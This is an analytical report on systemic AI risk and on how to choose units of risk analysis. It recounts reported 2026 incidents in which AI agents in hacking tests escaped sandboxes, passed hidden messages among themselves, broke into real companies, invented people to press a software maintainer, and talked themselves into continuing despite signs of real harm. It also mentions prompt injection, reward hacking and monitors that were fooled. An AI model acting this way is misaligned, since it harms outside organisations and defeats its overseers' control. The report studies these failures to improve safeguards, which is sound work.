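In a comment on the paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the scenario is plausible if developers can align individual AI systems cheaply, because people could ask a loyal AI adviser what was happening and how to protect themselves. He worried more about small groups deliberately seizing power. His objection is persuasive about whether people would understand what was happening, but less so about whether they would have the leverage to change it. An honest adviser can't make an employer need a worker, even if it can tell her that she is no longer needed. Her vote might still protect her, as long as elections continue to decide who governs.

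In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2025) disputes the expectation that owning shares and land will protect people who no longer earn wages. He points out that European aristocrats began the industrial age with much of the wealth and still lost power to newcomers. Property also depends on a state to enforce it, and many people own almost nothing. But the aristocrats' descendants were seldom destitute, so their history is better evidence for a loss of influence than for a catastrophe.

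### Damage that accumulates

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A superintelligence seizing control all at once would be a decisive catastrophe. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived destroys it.

Kasirzadeh's scenario combines manipulation, poor security, surveillance, falling trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. For example, fake news might lead people to ignore official warnings while unemployment strains public budgets and insecure AI agents spread through banks and power companies. An attack then cuts the electricity. People distrust the instructions they receive, the banks stay closed and the government has no money in reserve, so disorder outlasts the blackout and spreads to countries that depend on the affected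 one.

Such harms can matter more together than separately. In an imaginary country, the emergency services, the banks and the news media each have a 10 per cent chance of failing during a major blackout, and order breaks down only if all three fail. If they fail independently, order breaks down in 0.1 per cent of blackouts, or in 2.7 per cent if AI raises each chance to 30 per cent. Someone who studies only the banks would see their risk of failure triple but miss the 27-fold increase in the risk that order breaks down.

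The United Nations panel reports evidence for several elements of these scenarios. One post-training method made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and false claims were as persuasive as true ones. Attackers got coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read. The panel says researchers poorly understand how such effects on individuals add up to effects on society, because existing studies each look at a single point in time.

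Willis and colleagues make the main counterargument. AI may add disorder to existing problems, but in 2024 they found too little evidence that this would cause a global catastrophe within 30 years. People have also recovered from many past disasters. Kasirzadeh argues that AI could damage the means of recovery, including trust, money and working institutions, which would make past recoveries a less reliable guide. The theory's breadth is a harder problem. If every social ill counts towards the total, the theory can explain almost any collapse after it happens but can predict very few.

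### Failures among interacting agents

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, study a mechanism that is easier to observe. They describe three ways AI agents can fail together: agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents meant to compete may collude.

One experiment tested miscoordination between two AI drivers that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One was trained on American driving conventions and the other on Indian ones. They failed in most trials, even though each set of conventions works well in its own country. The same model without the special training seldom failed.

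In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found evidence of collusion, or something close to it, among German petrol stations that had apparently adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed how this can happen. Simple learning programs in a simulated market kept prices high and punished any program that undercut the others, although they had not been told to and could not communicate. An inspector who examined only one station's software might have found nothing wrong.

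Runaway feedback occurred in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. According to the regulators' report, an investment company was selling a large number of futures contracts through a program that set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent on the day. An automatic five-second pause in trading interrupted the process, and prices largely recovered within the hour.

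Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people can prevent collusion by using AI systems with different knowledge, abilities and roles, and having them check one another. That should help against a conspiracy, whose members must find and trust one another. It helps less against tacit collusion, which the pricing programs learned without any agreement, or against errors that models from different developers share. A five-second trading pause was enough to stop the fall in prices during the 2010 flash crash, so simple precautions may work well wherever somebody has the authority to impose them.

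The UN panel wants testers to evaluate the whole deployed system, including the model, its tools, its users and its surroundings, because agents that are safe on their own can fail when they operate together. This unit is larger than the one most developers test, but still much smaller than the world.

### What a world total hides

An explanation in terms of the whole system can leave out individual people. "Feedback among trading programs" correctly describes the 2010 crash, but it omits the person at the investment company who decided to run a selling program without a price limit. It also omits the trader in London whom US prosecutors charged in 2015 with manipulating the market on the day of the crash.

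Some failures are better analyzed at the level of a single firm than of the whole system. Willis and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of a fault in its new software. Better testing at the firm could have prevented the loss. An analyst who groups this loss with a market-wide failure under "automation in finance" may recommend new rules for every market to fix a problem that one firm could have fixed itself.

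Adding up harm across the world also hides who suffers it. Willis and colleagues point out that standard definitions of existential risk cover how far harm reaches but not which communities bear it. The United Nations panel reports that machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" and smallpox into syphilis in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. If medical AI saved a million lives a year in widely spoken languages and caused 20,000 deaths in neglected ones, the world total would correctly show 980,000 lives saved but give nobody a reason to fix the translations.

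The power to act is just as uneven. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. The UN panel also cites a count of 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. People who appeal to "the international community" are therefore asking most governments for something they can't deliver. Researchers who study risk at the global level can ask directly who is responsible. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, surveyed 272 experts on which risks are most severe, who is most vulnerable to them and who is most responsible for addressing them.

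### Why consensus reports leave things out

People who write a report together often find it easiest to settle a dispute by leaving the subject out. In 2007 the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Those figures excluded rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, which scientists did not yet understand well enough to estimate. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) warned that people seeking agreement can play down the extreme outcomes that policymakers most need to consider.

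Political pressure can have the same effect. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and in 2014 they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Governments don't have that power over either international report on AI. The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and no member has to endorse every sentence. But governments wrote the panel's mandate, which excludes military AI, so the panel also leaves out chemical and biological misuse where it involves the military.

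This leaves some of the most dangerous possibilities out of the UN report, including two that Willis and colleagues, who worked for one government, could discuss. An AI system might give leaders a false warning of a nuclear attack, or it might persuade them that a first strike would succeed.

The panel is also cautious about blame. In its discussion of elections, it mentions voice clones of "a sitting Head of State" and a presidential election that a court annulled after digital interference. It identifies the court as Romania's in a footnote, but does not name the candidates or the social media platform. It may have good legal reasons, since the case is still in dispute. Elsewhere it names ASML, TSMC and Nvidia as dominant suppliers. Market shares are easier to agree on than fault, so a consensus report is likely to describe who has power over AI better than it describes who has misused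 it.

### Testing a scenario that spans society

Researchers cannot run a controlled trial on civilisation, as they can with a drug, because there is no second civilisation to compare it with. The scenarios above also take years to unfold, involve many causes at once and may be irreversible by the time the evidence is clear.

One response is to divide a scenario into parts. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps scenarios as causal pathways, so that people can assess and interrupt them at particular stages. The evidence on oil states and petrol stations then becomes useful for assessing individual steps, but evidence that each step is likely doesn't show that the whole scenario is. If a scenario has six steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a 26 per cent chance. At 95 per cent a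 step, it has a 74 per cent chance. Two experts who disagree slightly about each step can therefore disagree widely about the outcome.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one sequence can also make a danger look too small, because other sequences may lead to the same outcome. If three independent sequences each have a 26 per cent chance of producing it, there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least one will.

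Early signs are often ambiguous too. Suppose someone gives gradual disempowerment a 10 per cent chance, then sees labour's share of income fall sharply. If that fall was 90 per cent likely under the theory and 80 per cent likely under ordinary automation, the estimate should rise only to 11 per cent. A more useful sign would be one that ordinary automation makes unlikely, such as governments that rely on taxes from AI companies becoming less responsive to voters. If that is 60 per cent likely under the theory and 10 per cent likely otherwise, seeing it should raise the estimate from 10 to 40 per cent. Some governments will probably come to rely on such taxes before others, which would let researchers compare them while the rest still have time to change course.

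## The 2026 test-environment incidents read at three levels

In the first seven months of 2026, AI models that were supposed to attack practice targets attacked real organisations instead. Developers run these tests to find out how much damage a model could do, so they switch off the filters that would block an attack and rely on a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems. An investigator can trace the same events to one company's badly run tests, to gaps in national law or to a weakness across the industry.

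### What happened

The most serious case began at OpenAI in May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents that were meant to work separately during training found that an internal service for installing software let them leave one another messages and reach the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service, and the staff who rebuilt it erased the messages without knowing their significance.

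Tests of hacking ability then resumed. By 8 July, agents stuck on a set of exercises called ExploitGym had started a new message board, and they soon searched other companies' systems for answers. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A few agents refused to join in. One that had paused over doubts about permission continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's marking program would also check how they had found it.

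Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and published the finding on 21 July. OpenAI had just disclosed a smaller escape, in which a model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

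OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found among 141,006 test runs. All three involved exercises from Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

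Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems. An unnamed research model broke into a third company and stopped when it realised the company was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

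The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a different kind of incident between 25 and 28 July, in which it had deliberately given the models internet access to see what they could do with a human attacker's resources. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

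Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked a company during a test, after a configuration error (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). People cited in Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* said the model also changed the company's internal systems. The programmer Simon Willison, who keeps a dated list of such cases, records that Irregular had set up Meta's test too, and that OpenAI disclosed an attack on a real website during another Irregular test (Willison, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May during a test by Irregular. Gemini ended each intrusion after recognising that the systems belonged to a real company.

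More cases emerged that autumn, some from training rather than tests. Outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a shared software library, in May, and had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation then searched its sites and found edits and failed attacks by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's models got into an Australian Medicare portal, and Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

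### One developer's tests, monitors and models

A developer investigating itself naturally starts with its own tests. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that Claude had no internet access, but didn't say which systems were off limits. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the settings of the test environment, so a single mistake was enough to defeat it. OpenAI's sandbox was more secure, and its agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI had also set them exercises that might have no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym exercises (22 per cent), and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face attack.

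OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight during the investigation. A warning also has to reach someone who understands it, and the warning in late May didn't reach anyone who did.

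In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but attacked about as often, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

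Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that stopped may have done so by chance, since it carried on in most replays.

Training could explain some of this behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's reasoning.

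The companies and AISI have adopted or promised most of the remedies that follow from this reading:

- Seal tests from the internet by default, check the seal before each run, and require a reason for any exception.
- Confirm that every exercise has a solution, and reward models in training for stopping when a task is impossible.
- Tell models what they must not do. "You should not access the internet" is an instruction, whereas "You do not have internet access" is a claim that may be false.
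- Monitor tests as they run, with the power to block an action or end the run.
- Decide in advance who must respond to an alarm. At OpenAI, staff should now pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
- Hold outside testers to the same rules.

These remedies depend on one another. When Anthropic tested new monitors that review finished runs, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to the same wrong conclusion, that its surroundings were simulated. It is also hard to confirm that training has improved a model's behaviour. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. But the newer models always stated first, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation.

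### Whose law, and whose victims

Governments have struggled to establish where the victims were. Anthropic did not name the organisations that its models broke into, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package could have been in any country. AISI, a British government body, tested an American model, which then tried to deceive people on an American website. AISI reported this voluntarily, as the UK does not require AI incidents to be reported.

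All four developers are American, so US authorities had the most direct power over them, but few rules designed for such incidents. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations, none of which existed yet.

Authorities and campaigners have turned to more general laws. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on other outlets' reporting, lists a Federal Trade Commission investigation into possible consumer harm. On 14 October the agency demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Consumer protection law fits these incidents poorly, because the models attacked organisations whether or not those organisations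 were customers.

Since 2 August, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can demand information and, if the answers fall short, evaluate a model itself, with access to source code. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

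The AI Act exempts research, testing and development, but it is unclear whether the exemption still applies after a model escapes. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question, and Bot Mutiny reports the arguments on both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing and was not written with escaping agents in mind. An unnamed Commission official answered that the EU would not police tests, but that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

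Scannell thinks whether the Act applies depends on what the company was doing, while the official thinks it depends on where the effects were felt. On Scannell's reading, the Act gives a European company no protection from a model that escapes during a test. On the official's reading, the company has some protection, but only after the harm has reached Europe, so the Commission would have no authority over a badly sealed test that happened to cause no harm. The official's reading might not cover Anthropic's cases either, because the Commission was still trying to find out whether any of the victims were organisations based in the EU.

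No formal investigation had opened by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources also suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

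The AI Office's powers here cover companies that provide models. They don't appear to extend to a contractor that only builds tests, so even a successful investigation would leave out an important participant.

### One contractor, four developers

Models from four leading American developers attacked outsiders within seven months, but most of the cases came from tests by one contractor, Irregular, so they were not four separate warnings. A shared supplier is another way for several developers to fail together. The main disclosures from July to September describe eleven cases, if each of the three companies that Gemini entered counts as one. Nine came from Irregular's tests: four at Anthropic, three at Google, and one each at Meta and OpenAI. In the OpenAI case and one of the Anthropic cases, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, so the two may have involved the same exercise.

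The cases also look more sudden than they were, because they became public between July and September but happened from January onwards. Anthropic searched for cases because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the two victims it could initially reach had noticed nothing. Google knew about its cases in July but disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Willison. Google explained that Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time. Anthropic's research model also stopped, so the public might never have heard of that case if Anthropic had followed a policy like Google's.

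But more searching can't account for everything. Hugging Face and AISI both caught recent or ongoing attacks through their own security monitoring. Neither case involved Irregular. The models at OpenAI got online by breaking out of a sandbox, while those at AISI used access they had been given. In both cases, models with their safeguards off then attacked outsiders while pursuing a very hard task, and nobody was watching the test as it ran.

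In its second search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four it already knew about. The company has run hacking tests since February 2025. If the scan went back that far, the lack of any serious case before January 2026 suggests that either the models or the tests had changed.

The number of cases depends heavily on how often models have the opportunity. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500, but many of those runs may never have had a working connection. AISI gave every run a connection, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35.

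Searching therefore explains much of why the cases became public together, and a shared contractor explains why there were so many. Neither explains why models from different developers attacked once they were online. Similar methods explain that better, since OpenAI and Anthropic both found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and both had tested capable models without safeguards or adequate monitoring.

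The role of competition is less clear. Anthropic admits that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, as one might expect in a race. But AISI, which has no products to release ahead of a rival, also failed to reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Precautions may fall behind rapid progress even without competition.

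The weak incentive to protect outsiders, described earlier for weapons safeguards, applies to testing too. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the strict controls it imposed in July slowed research.

The remedies at this level are common rules for everyone who tests powerful models, a duty to report incidents, and the coordinated pacing of AI development that Anthropic supports. The case for reporting is the strongest, because one company's disclosure has already led another to find its own incidents. Outside review across companies would also help. METR has investigated OpenAI's case with Redwood Research and has agreed to investigate Anthropic's, so it can compare evidence that neither developer has alone. Slower development would give everyone more time to improve their precautions, but would not by itself have closed the open connection in Irregular's tests.

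| Reading | Main cause | Remedy | Evidence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Badly designed tests, missing monitoring, and models that discounted signs of real harm | Sealed tests, live monitoring, clear limits and better training | Transcripts, replays and a training experiment | The contractor's other clients, and most of the cost to victims |
| One nation | Few binding rules for tests before release | Containment standards, mandatory reporting and powers to investigate | Companies chose what to disclose, and the AI Office found their documents insufficient | Victims and contractors beyond the law's reach |
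| The whole system | A shared contractor, similar methods, and capabilities that outran precautions | Common rules for testers, shared incident reports and coordinated pacing | Nine of eleven cases involved Irregular, and AISI made similar mistakes without a commercial rival | Differences between models, and the people who decided how to run each test |

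## How to choose a unit and combine several

Each reading of the 2026 incidents leads to a different remedy, so anyone acting on them must first choose a unit of analysis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places this choice at the start of risk management, before anyone identifies or measures a hazard. The choice determines which effects get attention, whom the analyst consults and what counts as success.

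People who skip this step tend to study whatever is easiest to measure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that most published estimates of AI risk measure what models can do. A model's score on a hacking test is one input to a risk estimate, which must also account for attackers, targets and the steps that lead from the model to the harm. The choice of unit determines which of these the analyst looks for.

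### From the decision to the boundary

The procedure below starts from a decision that somebody has to make:

1. Write down the decision, who will make it and the event that would set the harm in motion. "Should we spend more on network security this year?" is a decision, but "How dangerous is AI?" is not.
2. List everything the analysis holds fixed, such as rivals' safeguards, the number of attackers and the law.
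3. Ask whether each item would react to the decision. If it would, widen the boundary to include it.
4. Ask whether the unit acts as one. If its members want different things, or nobody can give orders to all of them, narrow the boundary.
5. When a result from one level feeds into another, pass it on as a stated quantity, with the harm it measures, the period it covers and the assumptions behind it.
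6. Check that two levels have not counted the same event or loss.
7. If moving the boundary reverses a conclusion, report both versions and the assumption that makes the difference.

The third step could continue indefinitely, because almost everything reacts a little to everything else. One way to limit it is to work out how strong an item's reaction would have to be to change the decision. The item can stay outside the boundary if only an implausibly strong reaction would change it.

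Engineers often use a simpler rule. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, advise putting inside the boundary whatever the system's designers can control. The designers of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radiation, but they can't control the wind or move the nearest city. They still count deaths in the city as losses. The rule works well for the wind, which doesn't react to the plant's design, but less well for thieves, who may respond to one company's better locks by trying another company.

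The fourth step applies to companies as well as governments. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* looked for gaps in the chain of command that developers describe in public. It found somebody with the authority to expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody with the matching authority to restrict it. Someone may hold that authority without appearing in any published document. If nobody does, an analyst who assumes that "the company" would pull back a dangerous model is assuming a decision that nobody there has the authority to make.

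### Rasmussen's layers and the AcciMap

Safety engineers have two established methods for tracing a danger across levels. The older one comes from Jens Rasmussen, whose group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began by designing controls for hazardous industrial plants. After studying accident records, the group extended its work from machines to their operators, then to managers and finally to lawmakers.

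Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) arranges these people in layers, with the government at the top and the hazardous process at the bottom. Laws, company policies and work plans pass down through the layers, and reports on what is happening pass back up. A different discipline usually studies each layer, so the links between them get little attention. The layers also change at different speeds. Technology changes faster than management, and management changes faster than legislation.

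Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Over time, different people had added heavy equipment, accepted overloaded lorries and too many passengers, moved the ship to a route with a different kind of berth, and put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to save money or time in one part of the operation, and none could see how the decisions would combine.

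Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, turn this idea into a diagram called an AcciMap. The analyst first picks a set of typical accidents and charts each one around its critical event, the moment when somebody loses control of the hazard. The analyst then draws a map with six levels:

- national government
- regulators and industry associations
- local government and company management
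- technical and operational managers
- physical events and the actions of people on the spot
- equipment and surroundings

Lines on the map connect each decision to the conditions it helped create. In one case, a tanker lorry crashed and spilled oil into a ditch that drained towards a town's water supply. The bottom of the map shows a boulder beside the road and another lorry blocking the way. The higher levels show the tank's design, delivery scheduling, the road maintenance budget and national transport policy.

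Each map explains only one accident, so the analyst next merges several into a general map for that type of accident. The analyst then uses the general map to list the decision-makers, interviews them about their normal work, and charts what information passes between them to find the weak links, which are the places to intervene.

Researchers have applied the method to the fatal Uber crash in Arizona discussed earlier. According to BTW Media's summary of the official investigation, the car's software detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her and discarding its record of her movement. It didn't determine that she was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. The operator was streaming a television programme and looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds. Investigators called the operator's failure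 to watch the road the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators.

*Models and methods for collision analysis* compared eight ways of analyzing this crash and favoured using the AcciMap with a map of the actors. Stanton and Salmon, in *Actor Map and AcciMap*, drew both maps to shift attention from the operator and the pedestrian to the wider influences on them. On such a map, the phone and the software go near the bottom, Uber's supervision of its operators above them, and the state's rules for road tests higher still. A regulator who looked only at the operator might ban phones in test cars, which would do nothing about the software.

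### Leveson's unsafe control actions

Analysts build an AcciMap from past accidents. To look for possible future ones, they can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, in which somebody or something gives orders, receives feedback and keeps a process within safe limits.

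*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies its four steps to an AI agent that writes software inside a developer:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is the loss of human control over the company's code. One hazard is that the safeguards don't match what the model can do.
2. Draw the control structure. Safety staff oversee software engineers and the agent, the engineers also direct the agent, and the agent changes the code. Feedback passes back up.
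3. Look for control actions that would be unsafe. For example, safety staff might order the agent to shut down only after it has done harm.
4. Explain how each could happen. The staff might recognise the danger in time but have to wait for approval, or the warning might sit in a queue.

The third step is narrower than it sounds, because *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists only four ways a control action can be unsafe. Somebody may fail to give an order that safety requires, give an unsafe order, give a safe order too early or too late, or stop an action too soon or continue it for too long.

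In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt the method for people who run systems containing AI, and try it on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They point out that AI systems can contribute to a loss even when every one of them works exactly as its developers trained it. But they study a simple system with one controller, and leave systems with several AI agents or no single controller for later work.

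That limit matters more as the boundary widens. Leveson and Thomas count laws, courts and insurance as forms of control, so STPA can cover a whole country. An analyst who applied STPA to the whole world would quickly find that nobody is in control, but couldn't use the method to determine who should be.

### What a fault tree leaves out

The traditional alternative is a fault tree. The analyst starts with an accident, works back to the failures that could cause it, and joins them with "and" or "or". If the failures are independent, the analyst can calculate the probability of the accident from theirs.

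Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that an intruder gets into the network where Company A keeps its model's weights, and a 10 per cent chance that the alarm then misses the intruder. If stealing the weights requires both, the probability of theft is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent a year.

An analyst using STPA would also ask what happens when the alarm works. At Company A, two managers have to approve cutting the connection, and the thief may finish copying before both have answered. If that happens in 45 per cent of the cases where the alarm works, it adds 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.45, or about 8 percentage points, to the risk, even though the alarm worked and both managers followed the rules. The total risk is then about 10 per cent, five times the first estimate.

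Leveson and Thomas describe a real accident in which no part failed. A rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the ship's motion set off the devices, and the disabled cars brought the ferry service to a standstill until tow trucks arrived.

An AcciMap also differs from a fault tree by including the decisions of people who made no mistake, if a different decision could have changed the outcome. Rasmussen and Svedung say they aimed it at improving systems, "not at allocation of responsibility". They think fault trees and similar charts are adequate for stable technology such as nuclear plants, but less so where people and companies keep adapting.

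Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Since they developed and teach the method, independent comparisons would be better evidence. STPA also depends on judgement, so two analysts with the same documents may draw different control structures.

Neither STPA nor a set of AcciMaps produces a probability. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* doesn't even rank the hazards it finds, because developers haven't published the data. Both methods therefore work best with a fault tree, which can include a route to harm once one of them has revealed it. Company A's second calculation includes a route in this way.

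### Two developers and a thief

Company A could now let the engineer on duty cut the connection without approval. Suppose this removes the delay and lowers the yearly risk of theft from 10 to 2 per cent. If the unit is Company A, its risk falls by 80 per cent, and the decision looks easy.

The things held fixed include Company B, which has an equally dangerous model and its own 10 per cent risk of theft. If thefts are independent, the formula for combining developers' risks gives a 19 per cent chance that thieves copy at least one model in a year. Company A's change alone lowers that to 11.8 per cent, a reduction of 38 per cent. If both companies make the change, it falls to 4 per cent.

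The thieves are on the list too, and they may react. The table shows what happens if some of those whom Company A keeps out succeed at Company B instead:

| | Risk at A | Risk at B | At least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company acts | 10% | 10% | 19.0% |
| A acts and no thieves switch | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| A acts and half of them switch | 2% | 14% | 15.7% |
| A acts and all of them switch | 2% | 18% | 19.6% |
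| Both companies act | 2% | 2% | 4.0% |

If all the thieves switch, the conclusion reverses. The expected number of thefts stays at 0.2 a year, but two thefts are less likely to fall in the same year, so the chance of at least one rises slightly. The conclusion reverses only if Company B's risk rises above about 17 per cent, which would take nine in ten of the thefts that Company A prevents happening at Company B instead. Company A can reasonably go ahead unless it has evidence that thieves switch this often, and it should report the 17 per cent figure with its decision.

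The 19 per cent figure may also count some thefts twice. Suppose that a single break-in at a supplier would expose both companies' weights, and that this accounts for 5 of the 10 percentage points of risk at each company. The chance of at least one theft before anybody acts is then 14.7 per cent. An official who asked each company for its risk and combined the answers as if they were independent would overstate the total and overlook the supplier.

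### Adding states

Company A's 2 per cent covers theft by criminals but not by a leading foreign state, which would have a 30 per cent chance of success in any year it tried. Whether Company A has to defend itself against that state depends partly on international politics.

Anthropic makes this dependence explicit in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate AI research, it recommends that developers have enough security to stop the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers and states within such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. The same company with the same model might therefore need much stronger security without such a regime than with one.

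Suppose there is no regime and the foreign state tries every year. Criminals then pose a 2 per cent risk and the state a 30 per cent risk, so the chance that somebody outside any safety regime steals Company A's weights is 1 − 0.98 × 0.70, or 31.4 per cent. If Company A halves the risk from criminals to 1 per cent, the total falls only to 30.7 per cent. Now suppose the state joins a regime, with a 10 per cent chance that it doesn't really comply. The risk from the state falls from 30 per cent to 3, and the total falls to 4.9 per cent.

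Company A can't produce the 10 per cent figure by testing its own network. It needs a government or an international inspector to estimate how likely each state is to cheat, and to specify which states and what period the estimate covers. An assurance that "the regime is credible" is too vague to use. Company A should in turn tell the government that its 2 per cent covers only criminals, or officials may assume that it covers everyone.

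What counts as a loss can also differ between the two levels. A foreign state that obeyed every safety rule might still use stolen weights to catch up with Company A's country. Somebody concerned only with catastrophic misuse might see little harm in that theft, but the government of Company A's country would probably consider it serious. Adding the two assessments together would treat different harms as if they were the same.

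### For and against a single narrow unit

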